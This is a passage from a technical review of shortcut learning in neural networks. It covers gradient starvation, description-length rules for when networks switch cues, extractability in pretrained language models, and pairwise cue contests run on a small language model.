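The difference between the cues is exactly zero in the first eight derivatives of the sensitivity and appears only in the ninth, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but little information about its strength. An evaluator should therefore not use this table to forecast test answers.

The theorem about linear networks also does not establish that they ignore scale when cues are fully confounded, as happens when each class shrinks to a single point. Each cue's contribution to the single eigenfunction is then proportional to α²μ, so a conflict test would show a linear network following the more amplified of two equally predictive cues. The theorem does not count this as bias because it measures only how the pattern responds to further rescaling.

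### How the first cue removes the signal for the others

Eigenvalues explain why a network learns one cue before another, and *gradient starvation* is an explanation of why the slower cue may not catch up. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that when one cue appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some, the frequent cue slows the learning of the rarer one.

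The effect comes from the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. For two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the network's output. The strength of the training signal from that example is:

1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, m is about 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once the network is confidently right, with m = 5, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. In the training set of red circles and green squares, learning colour raises m for every example, so these examples no longer change the weights much. Learning shape could still improve the answers on green circles, but the training set contains none. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for XOR cues depends on the same weakening of the signal.

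Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a definition. They treat a cue as a direction in the space of the network's gradients, with a strength s. Cue i starves cue j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

z_j* is the response to cue j at the end of training. They prove that this happens whenever two cues have different strengths and share examples, with the stronger cue starving the weaker. The proof covers two classes and two cues, a kernel that stays constant and only slight overlap between the cues. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem cannot separate their effects.

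A small change in the data can sharply change which features a network uses. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the classes slightly apart, so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

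If a network's confidence removes the training signal, keeping the network from becoming confident should restore it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with *spectral decoupling*, which penalises the square of the network's output. In their dataset of coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that classified perfectly by shape would score 75%.

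| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, coloured images | 23.7% |
| With the penalty, coloured images | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, grey images | 73.0% |

The penalised network still learned colour. On images with the digit removed, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, about what a network would score by following colour. But the penalised network's colour-based predictions were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. This is good evidence that ordinary training had suppressed shape, but weaker evidence that the penalty is a remedy, because the researchers tuned its settings using the test images, which requires already knowing about the shortcut.

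The task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers tuned four settings for this version.

Starvation under cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of shortcuts, because Hermann and colleagues trained networks with squared error and still found a bias. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared error. They also found shortcuts in ResNet-18 under cross-entropy, squared error and the penalty, although the evidence on real photographs is thin. On Waterbirds, the network's predictions matched their shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%.

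### Large clusters and two results on linear networks

Lim and colleagues look for the cause in the number of examples. They describe a training set as a collection of clusters, such as waterbirds on water (many examples) and waterbirds on land (few). In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue for the direction towards cluster k is then:

λ_k = S + π_k × ‖μ_k‖²

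π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average variance within clusters. The network therefore learns the direction of a large cluster first. After training with squared error, the weight on that direction has the size:

w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (S + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

The variance S determines whether the advantage lasts. The table lists the weights for two clusters at distance 1, one with 45% of the examples and the other with 5%.

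| Variance within clusters | Weight, large cluster | Weight, small cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

When the clusters are tight, the network eventually fits both about equally well, but when they are spread out, the large one dominates even after training ends. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on four clusters in a plane.

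This result can be reconciled with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two papers varied different properties of the data and used different standards of comparison. Hermann and colleagues changed a cue's amplification, which scales its signal and noise together, while Lim and colleagues changed how many examples belong to each cluster. Hermann and colleagues also subtract the reliance of the best linear classifier for the training data, whereas the formula for w_k describes the best linear fit itself. A linear network that reached this fit would have zero shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' measure but would still favour the majority cluster by Lim and colleagues' measure.

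The theoretical results also differ because Hermann and colleagues assume almost no variance within classes, and under that condition cluster size has no effect. Lim and colleagues argue that this assumption is risky because images within a cluster vary a good deal. The second measure is more relevant to an evaluator's practical concerns, since even the model that best fits a skewed training set can fail in deployment.

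### A slower shortcut that the kernel score missed

The availability score of Lim and colleagues measures how well a labelling aligns with the top eigenvectors of the kernel. They report a case in which it gives the wrong answer. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained ResNet-18 from random weights, then compared three ways of labelling the images:

- the true label
- a mixed label, which is positive only for waterbirds on water
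- a background label, which is positive for any bird on water

The mixed label had a higher availability than the true label, and the background label had a lower one throughout training. Yet the trained network's answers on test images were closest to the background label, which a ranking by availability would have placed last.

The error came from another shortcut, which was to answer "landbird" every time. The network began with this answer because 78% of the training images showed landbirds. The true and mixed labels are also mostly "landbird", so they scored well by resembling this first answer. The background label, which had a predictivity of 0.95, took over later. Balancing the classes before measuring availability might avoid this error, but a strong first shortcut of another kind could still hide a second one.

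The score also rises as the shortcut's correlation with the true label increases, so it does not measure only availability as Hermann and colleagues define it. An evaluator who combined the score with predictivity could count predictivity twice.

### The share of variance a cue explains

Another measure requires less computation and uses only the images. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that a network first learns the cue that explains the most variance in the raw data. They used digits labelled as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, with 90% of one class in red and 90% of the other in green. To measure a cue's share of the variance, they grouped the images by that cue and calculated how much of the total variance came from differences between the group averages. Colour explained 25.43% and the digit class 16.61%. As expected, the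 network learned colour quickly at the start of training.

The digit class's share of the variance is misleading because it mostly reflects colour. The two digit classes differ in average colour by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the full difference between red and green. Squaring this gives 0.64, and 0.64 × 25.43% is 16.3%, nearly all of the digit class's share. Digit shape itself explains less than 1% of the variance. This correction strengthens the support for the prediction, but the method could not separate the two cues in a fully confounded set, where grouping by colour and grouping by digit would produce the same two groups and the same share.

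Li, Gai and Zhang connect variance to the kernel with a theorem. It limits the angle between the main directions of variation in the data and the top eigenvectors of the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network:

sin(angle) ≤ (3 / 2π) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ²) / δ

N is the number of examples, ρ is the greatest similarity between any two of them, and δ is the gap between the eigenvalues of the included directions and the next eigenvalue. The bound is useful only when its right-hand side is less than 1, because a sine never exceeds 1. If a large dataset contains two almost identical images, ρ is close to 1 and δ must exceed about 48% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, a condition few image collections are likely to meet. The researchers' plots are better evidence, because the two main directions of the coloured digits separated the colours in both the raw pixels and the network's initial gradients.

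Another of their theorems explains why noise can increase reliance on a shortcut. In a simplified model, noise completely hides a direction whose strength is below the noise level. A direction at twice the noise level remains mostly recoverable, and the squared overlap between the true and estimated directions is 0.75. Noise should therefore hide a faint intended cue before it hides a strong spurious one. Consistent with this, adding random noise to the digit images increased the bias towards colour, although the noise carried no information about the label.

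With little noise, the network came to rely more on the digit than on colour later in training. The share of variance predicted which cue it would learn first but not which one it would rely on at the end, by which time the 10% of images with the less common colour had influenced its weights.

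## Description length, the amount of data and pretraining

The experiments so far measured a cue's availability in pixels, training time, boundary pieces or amplification, none of which can be added to the cue's predictivity. Description length expresses both availability and predictivity in bits, so the two can be added in a single rule. That rule also includes the number of training examples, which the other measures leave out.

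### Two costs in bits

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a training set, and Bob already has the inputs. She can send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by the corrections Bob needs where the rule is wrong or unsure. The total is the *two-part description length*:

total = L + N × e

L is the number of bits needed to state the predictor, N is the number of examples, and e is the average number of bits needed to correct each one. The correction for an example is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. A predictor that is right 89% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 89% needs an average of 0.5 bits per example, which falls to 0.1 bits if both figures are 98.7%.

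Take a simple cue that costs 100 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, and a complex cue that costs 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The totals are equal when 100 + 0.5N = 1,000 + 0.1N, which gives N = 900 / 0.4 = 2,250. With fewer examples the simple cue gives the shorter description, and with more examples the complex one does. In general:

switching size = (L_complex − L_simple) / (e_simple − e_complex)

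The table also includes listing the labels at one bit each and using a very complex cue that takes 5,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.02.

| Examples | List of labels | Simple cue | Complex cue | Very complex cue | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 1,010 | 5,002 | List |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 | 5,020 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 | 5,200 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,100 | 11,000 | 7,000 | Very complex |

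Listing the labels corresponds to a network that memorises its training set. Marty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that this is the best solution when there are so few examples that describing any rule would take more bits than the rule saves.

In a fully confounded training set, such as the red circles and green squares, both cues have the same error. The denominator is then zero, and the simpler cue gives the shorter description regardless of the number of examples. More data can change the preferred cue only if the cues predict different labels for some of the examples.

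The rule describes an ideal compressor. Gradient descent doesn't calculate description lengths, so researchers have to test whether the networks it trains follow the rule anyway.

### Do networks switch where the rule predicts?

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The digit is the intended cue, and the images contain up to two others. The images fall into two groups. In one group low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. The rightmost column of pixels can also hold a watermark, which is a pattern of 32 black or white pixels. Each group has its own bank of K patterns from which its watermarks are drawn.

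They set up two contests:

- **Colour against digit.** A quarter of the images belong to the second group, so colour alone has a predictivity of 0.75. The digit is always right but harder to learn. There is no useful watermark.
- **Digit against watermark.** The groups are equal in size, so colour alone predicts nothing. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limits the digit to 85%. A network that recognises the watermark knows the group, and the group and the colour together give the label every time. With K = 50, the network has to memorise 100 patterns to do this.

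To predict the outcome, they needed L for each candidate. The size of the smallest sufficient network, which Scimeca and colleagues used in place of Kolmogorov complexity, is not a number of bits, so Marty and colleagues used *prequential coding* instead. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends the first label, both train on it, and she uses the trained network to encode the next label, and so on. The network's weights never have to be sent. The cost of the predictor is the extra loss along the way:

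L ≈ Σ (loss on example i after training on the earlier ones − final loss)

If the loss on each new example is 1 bit for the first 100, 0.6 for the next 100 and 0.5 after that, L is 100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1 = 60 bits. By this measure, a cue is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

They obtained a learning curve for each candidate by shuffling every other cue, which left the network only one way to predict the labels. They retrained from random weights at a series of increasing dataset sizes because retraining after every example would take too long. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates. A network that has learned only the rough shapes of the digits takes fewer bits to describe than a fully trained one but makes more errors.

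Finally, they trained ordinary networks on the original data at many sizes and measured reliance by shuffling one cue at a time in the test images. The observed switching size is the smallest size at which shuffling the new cue lowers accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

As predicted, the networks adopted colour before digit in one contest and digit before watermark in the other. Marty and colleagues varied the noise in the cues and the number of watermark patterns, and across all these settings the predicted and observed switching sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, because it can occur even when every prediction is wrong by the same factor.

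This is strong evidence for the rule, because predictions based on each cue alone were tested against competition between cues. The evidence covers only one kind of task and one kind of network, fully connected with two hidden layers. Marty and colleagues chose this small setting because each point on a learning curve requires a full training run.

Under this rule, the amount of data needed rises quickly as the shortcut becomes more predictive. A cue with a predictivity of 0.75 leaves 0.81 bits per example, one with 0.9 leaves 0.47, and one with 0.99 leaves 0.08. If the digit eventually leaves no error, raising colour's predictivity from 0.75 to 0.9 multiplies the switching size by 1.7, and raising it from 0.75 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10.

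Some earlier results may fit the rule even though they look like exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a linear cue with 40,000 examples, although the slab cues were more accurate. The linear cue was uninformative in 10% of examples, leaving one bit of error in each, so switching would have saved about 4,000 bits. The rule therefore predicts a switch only if a slab cue's description is less than 4,000 bits longer than the linear cue's, and nobody has measured that difference.

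The rule has no term for training time, which is a clearer limit. Marty and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but Paren's transformer trained for a fixed number of steps and learned long parity cues less well with more data.

### When more data makes a network less reliable

More data helps the network choose the digit over colour, because it eventually stops using colour as a shortcut. But more data does harm when the competing cue is a watermark. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the network began to use the watermark, which would fail on images from a new source.

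Combining the two gives a range of dataset sizes within which the network relies on the intended cue. If the complex cue in the first table is the intended one, the network relies on it from 2,250 examples up to 50,000, where it switches to the very complex cue. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the amount of training data could protect against complex shortcuts. A developer would need some knowledge of both limits to do this, and the upper one depends on a cue the network has not yet started to use.

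### A jump in theory, a gradual change in practice

The ideal compressor drops one cue completely when it adopts another. Real networks switched gradually and used both cues near the dataset size where the switch occurred. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their list of candidate predictors, each of which used a separate set of cues. A predictor that uses part of the complex cue and keeps some of the simple one could have a shorter description than a predictor that uses only one of them.

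How networks learn may be another reason. Qiu and colleagues tracked the competition between cues during training, using parity cues of adjustable length and new examples at every step. They counted the epochs until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the intended cue. Shorter spurious cues delayed this more, as did a larger share λ of examples in which the cues agreed. Even a spurious cue almost as long as the intended one caused a substantial delay.

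The delay hardly depended on λ up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is the strength of the training signal at the start. Leaving out constants, their formulas imply that the signal for a spurious cue of s bits, relative to an intended cue of c bits, is:

(2λ − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

Here n is the number of inputs, and the spurious cue gets ahead only if the expression is more than 1. With 100 inputs and a spurious cue that is two bits shorter, the expression equals 100 × (2λ − 1), so λ only needs to be above 0.505. Hidden units that have learned the spurious cue are also much harder to retrain when λ is high.

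Even at λ = 0.99, the network in these experiments eventually learned the intended cue perfectly. This result agrees with the description-length rule, since the supply of new examples was unlimited. With limited data, the slower learning left the network less accurate on examples where the cues disagreed.

The two approaches give different numbers. After the network has learned the spurious cue, the training signal for the intended cue is proportional to 4λ(1 − λ). Raising λ from 0.75 to 0.9 weakens this signal by a factor of 2.1, and raising λ from 0.75 to 0.99 weakens it by a factor of 19. The switching size changes by factors of 1.7 and 10 over the same ranges. The training signal describes the speed of learning and the switching size describes the amount of data needed, so the factors need not match. But an evaluator who used either formula to estimate the other quantity could be wrong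 by a factor of two.

Qiu and colleagues also found that different hidden units learned the two cues. They model the output as a sum:

output = γ_c × (intended cue) + γ_s × (spurious cue)

Each cue is coded as −1 or +1. Before the network learns the intended cue, the best value of γ_s is log(λ / (1 − λ)), which is 0.4 when λ is 0.6 and 4.6 when λ is 0.99. The answers in a conflict test change as soon as γ_c exceeds γ_s, but the best value of γ_s approaches zero only as γ_c grows without limit.

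In the experiments, the network gradually lost the spurious cue when λ was about 0.6, but when λ was high, even a penalty on large weights did not remove it. A network that passes a conflict test may therefore still be less confident, or make more mistakes, when the old spurious cue indicates a different answer.

### What pretraining makes cheap

All of these networks started from random weights. Developers now usually start from a model already trained on a large, general dataset and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Marty and colleagues note that such a model already contains some of the structure a predictor needs, so describing the predictor takes fewer additional bits.

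If pretraining reduced the description length of the complex cue in the worked example from 1,000 bits to 300, the switching size would fall from 2,250 examples to 500. Below 100 bits, the complex cue would give the shorter total description at every size, even in a fully confounded training set. For a pretrained model, the relevant description length is therefore the number of bits needed to read the cue from the model's existing representations.

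Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, developed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, with each distinct word keeping the same tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The table shows accuracy and description length, in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 words.

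| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags than the real ones, so description length indicates that the model represents the real tags better. Accuracy alone would give the opposite, less sensible order.

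These figures come from prequential coding, which Voita and Titov call the online code. They trained the probe on 0.1% of the data, used it to encode the next 0.1%, and continued with larger and larger portions. They also tried a method that encodes the probe's weights explicitly, with fewer bits for weights that need less precision. The two methods gave very similar results. Description length was also stable across ten probe settings, whereas conclusions based on accuracy depended on the setting.

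The online code can also rank cues that all have a probe accuracy of 100%. It adds up the results over a range of dataset sizes, so the evaluator does not have to choose a single size.

### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict which cue a fine-tuned language model would adopt. They started from a puzzle about BERT, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the words are the same. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time.

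They proposed that two quantities decide the matter. One is *extractability*, how easily the model can learn to detect a cue after pretraining. They measured it by description length, and compared the cues with a ratio:

relative extractability = (description length of the spurious cue) / (description length of the intended cue)

A ratio above 1 means the intended cue is easier to extract. The other quantity is the evidence against the spurious cue, which is the share of training examples that contain the spurious cue but not the intended one. In all other training examples, the cues are either both present or both absent.

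Their measure of extractability comes from fine-tuning the whole pretrained model to detect a single cue, whereas an ordinary probe keeps the model frozen. The description length therefore reflects how quickly the model can adapt as well as what it already represents.

They first tested the idea on artificial sequences of ten numbers, using an *LSTM*, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The spurious cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended cue was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy, the network made no errors even when only 0.1% of examples provided evidence. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even when a large share of examples provided evidence.

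The description lengths in this experiment are not the shortest possible. For the cue that the first and last numbers match, the length was about 398,000 bits for 200,000 examples, although listing the labels takes only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted when they had little data and predicted the next block badly. The lengths can still rank the cues, but using them in the formula for the switching size would be a mistake.

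The main experiment used grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences built from templates. In one dataset, the intended cue was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious cue was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The teachers of the lawyer sing" has both cues, while "The teachers of the lawyer sings" has only the spurious one. The experiment used 20 such pairs, covering three grammatical rules and spurious cues such as sentence length, tense and particular words.

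For each pair, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on about 2,000 sentences, with evidence in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and repeated each run with three seeds. They recorded the smallest share of evidence at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. (The F-score combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) In a later summary, they compared extractability with the average F-score over all shares. The table gives the rank correlations with relative extractability.

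| Model | Evidence needed | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The models needed less evidence to learn the intended cue the easier it was to extract. When it was clearly easier to extract than the spurious cue, they learned it even from fully confounded training sets. Such training sets matter most for a forecast because their labels fit both cues equally well.

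The LSTM's correlations are hard to interpret because the model could learn the intended cue alone in only 11 of the 20 pairs. For GPT-2, a correlation of −0.50 leaves many pairs out of order. The 20 pairs also share a few grammatical rules and types of spurious cue, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated pairs would.

In most cases the ratio predicted the outcome better than the description length of either cue alone. The difference between the two lengths also predicted it, and the two-part rule needs the difference. The rule also converts evidence into bits. If 1% of 2,000 examples contain only the spurious cue, following that cue leaves about 142 bits of error in total. The rule then predicts that a model will adopt the intended cue if its description is less than 142 bits longer than that of the spurious cue. The limit is 21 bits if 0.1% of examples contain only the spurious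 cue, and 752 bits if 10% do. Nobody has tested these thresholds on language models, since Lovering and colleagues compared only ranks.

They warn that an easily extracted cue can keep a model from learning a harder one that it could have learned if the easier cue were absent. Developers often expect fine-tuning to teach a model whatever cues a task requires. They also note that the study is correlational. To show that extractability determines which cue a model adopts, researchers would have to change a cue's extractability before fine-tuning and check whether the model adopts a different cue.

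### The same claim under reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces text and training makes highly rewarded text more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with this method in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews with a short prefix added. They rewarded a positive continuation if the prefix contained the intended cue and a negative one if it didn't. A second model scored how positive the text was.

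For each of their six main tasks, the table lists the smallest share of evidence that gave a high reward on prompts with only the spurious cue.

| Intended cue | Spurious cue | Relative extractability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High score out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| The word "film" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
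| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

With no evidence, the average reward on prompts that contained only one of the cues rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlations as statistically significant and plot them, but don't state the coefficients. The last two columns of the table give a rank correlation of −0.94. This is stronger than any of the correlations for supervised fine-tuning, but it is based on six tasks, and the researchers designed the first and last of these so that one cue would be practically impossible to extract.

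The model did not always learn the intended cue from the evidence. It was tested on prompts that contained only the intended cue, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. More evidence clearly raised the reward on these prompts in the task with scores out of 10, but the results for the other tasks were mixed. The model may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt. When spaces were the intended cue and the share of evidence was large, it seems to have used neither cue and written negative text every time.

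Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs that did not earn a high reward on prompts with neither cue, reasoning that developers would discard such models too. The results therefore describe which cue a model adopts if training succeeds. Larger models and tasks with many competing cues might behave differently.

### Why pretraining strength might not carry over

The extractability rule assumes that fine-tuning favours whatever pretraining made easy to extract. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) calculates when this holds for a *diagonal linear network*, a simple model that gives each input its own weights and outputs a weighted sum of the inputs.

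When many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data, training this network leads to the set with the smallest total penalty. The penalty depends on the scale of the weights before pretraining, on how that scale is divided between the layers, and on the values to which developers reset the output layer before fine-tuning. In one limiting case it is:

penalty = Σ β_i² / |b_i|

β_i is the weight on input i after fine-tuning, and b_i is its weight after pretraining. Inputs that mattered in pretraining are therefore cheap to use again.

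The formula from Anguita and colleagues can be applied to two cues that predict the label equally well, although they did not study spurious cues. If colour and shape always agree in the fine-tuning data, their weights only have to add up to 1. The penalty is smallest when each cue's weight is proportional to its strength in pretraining. If colour was four times as strong as shape, colour gets a weight of 0.8 and shape gets 0.2, so the network follows colour whenever the two disagree.

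If the initial weights, or those of the new output layer, are very large, the penalty becomes Σ β_i². The strengths from pretraining then have no effect, and colour and shape get equal weights. If the output layer dominated during pretraining and developers reset it to small values, the penalty becomes Σ |β_i|, which favours solutions that use few inputs. This penalty also does not depend on pretraining, and it favours neither colour nor shape, because every division of the weight between them has the same total.

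Between these extremes, a network can favour pretrained inputs and also favour using few of them. Anguita and colleagues prove that these preferences trade off, so no setting maximises both.

They also pretrained a ResNet on 98 categories of photographs and fine-tuned it on two more, repeating this for 50 randomly chosen pairs. Changing the scale of the weights affected accuracy on new images broadly as the theory predicted. These experiments did not include conflict tests. Still, the theory gives reason to expect that two models could adopt different cues if developers initialised them differently, even when the cues are equally extractable.

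### A cheaper measure of what training adds

The method of Marty and colleagues takes many training runs for each cue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a related quantity that requires only one:

excess description length = (total loss when the model first sees each example) − n × (final loss on test data)

Here n is the number of training examples. If 1,000 examples had a total loss of 400 bits when the model first saw them, and the final test loss is 0.1 bits per example, training gave the model about 300 bits of information that applies to new data (400 − 1,000 × 0.1). Developers can calculate this from an ordinary training log and a test set.

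Donoway and colleagues use a description-length measure to distinguish drawing out an ability that a model already has, which takes few bits, from teaching it a new one, which takes many. They report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed to learn a task that uses the skill by a factor of about 10 to 100.

This is the kind of intervention Lovering and colleagues called for, since it changes, before fine-tuning begins, how easily a model can learn something. In the worked example, a tenfold reduction would bring the complex cue down to 100 bits and eliminate the simple cue's advantage. But Donoway and colleagues measured the information needed for a whole task, not which of two cues a model adopted, so the causal test of extractability still needs to be done.

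A single measurement on a confounded training set cannot show which cue a model learned, because the result could be 300 bits whether the model absorbed information about colour or about shape. An evaluator would need a separate run for each cue, on data where only that cue predicts the label. All the runs would need to use the same training method, because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate.

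### What an evaluator would have to measure

Most of the quantities in these rules are available before the main training run, but the most important one is not.

| Quantity | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|
| Number of training examples | A count |
| Predictivity of each cue | Labels for the cue in the training data |
| Share of examples that separate the cues | Labels for both cues in the training data |
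| Description length of each cue | Training or fine-tuning on that cue alone |

Measuring a cue's description length requires examples in which that cue varies and its rival does not. Lovering and colleagues measured it for the intended cue by training a classifier to separate sentences with both cues from sentences with only the spurious one. A conflict test needs the same sentences, so measuring description length, like estimating complexity, saves work only if evaluators can reuse the result.

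An evaluator with the description lengths of 20 cues could forecast the outcomes for all 190 pairs without testing each pair. This works only if a cue's description length does not depend much on its rival. Cruz and colleagues' figures are slightly encouraging, but they show only that a cue's description length changes little with its role. The hyphen had a description length of 171 as the spurious cue and 159 as the intended one, and the corresponding figures for the number of spaces were 897 and 907, but the two cues were each other's rivals in both tasks.

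Description lengths are also specific to the model used to measure them. Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to measure them for a larger version of GPT-2, so they used the smaller model's figures. The average reward again rose with relative extractability. If this result holds more widely, evaluators could measure cues on a small model and predict which ones a larger model from the same family would adopt, at least when the cues' description lengths are far apart.

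## Scoring cues by pairwise contests in language models

Measuring cues one at a time is enough to predict every pairing only if a cue's score depends little on its rival. The 2026 study that trained a language model on Spanish code and English prose tested this assumption by setting 37 text cues against each other in pairs and recording which cue won each contest and by how much. The researchers then checked whether one number per cue, its *feature strength*, could account for the results.

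### How a contest works

Each cue has two values. Some cues are surface properties, such as the language of a passage or whether it contains many numbers. Others concern style (confident or hedged), structure (a story or an explanation) or content (lying or accurate). Others are *triggers*, exact marks such as the word "walnut" planted once in the text.

Two such cues give four kinds of passage. Two kinds form the training set, and the other two form the conflict test.

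| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, labelled X | Conflict test |
| English | Conflict test | Training, labelled Y |

The training set is fully confounded. The researchers could build all four kinds of passage for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They also ran each pair in reverse (for example, training on English code and Spanish prose and testing on the other two kinds), for a total of 1,326 contests.

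Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended value of both cues. Simple code applied the mechanical cues, such as *leetspeak*, which replaces the letters a, e, i, o and s with digits. Both classes covered the same topics, so that the topic would not reveal the label. For code versus prose, every topic was about programming. For medical versus everyday passages, one topic paired reopening a blocked artery with reopening a clogged drain.

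The researchers ran most of the contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained three kinds of classifier:

- **Fine-tuning.** The model reads a passage and a question asking which category it belongs to, and training adjusts all the weights so that it answers with the right letter.
- **A passage-averaged probe.** The model stays frozen, and a linear probe reads its activations averaged over every token (a word or part of a word) in the passage.
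- **A decision-token probe.** The model also stays frozen, but the probe reads only the activations at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer.

### From answers to strengths

The researchers score a contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. The unit is the *nat*, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The margin for language over code is:

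margin = ½ × (log-odds of X on Spanish prose + log-odds of Y on English code)

Both terms are positive if the classifier follows language and negative if it follows code. Suppose an imaginary classifier gives these answers:

| Test passages | Answer that fits language | Average probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | X | 99% | 4.6 |
| English code | Y | 90% | 2.2 |

Language wins by (4.6 + 2.2) / 2 = 3.4 nats. The researchers model this margin as a difference between two strengths:

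margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every cue's strength would not change any prediction.

Suppose that language also beats hedging by 5.0 nats and code beats hedging by 2.0. These two margins imply that language should beat code by 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0, close to the 3.4 in the table. No set of strengths fits all three margins exactly, so the researchers choose the strengths that minimize the sum of squared errors. These are 2.8 for language, −0.5 for code and −2.3 for hedging.

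A margin in nats reflects how confident the classifier is as well as which cue it follows. Raising a probability from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 nats but changes hardly any answers. The average can also hide opposite results on the two kinds of passage. Log-odds of +9 on one kind and −1 on the other average to a clear win of 4, even though the classifier follows the losing cue on half of the test. Such splits were probably uncommon, since the two kinds of passage differed by a median of only 1.3 nats. The researchers tried but failed to predict which kind would show the larger margin.

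### Predicting the pairs left out

To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest, and predicted the missing margin.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| R² of the predicted margin | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Triples in which the winners form a consistent order | 98.4% | 99.7% |

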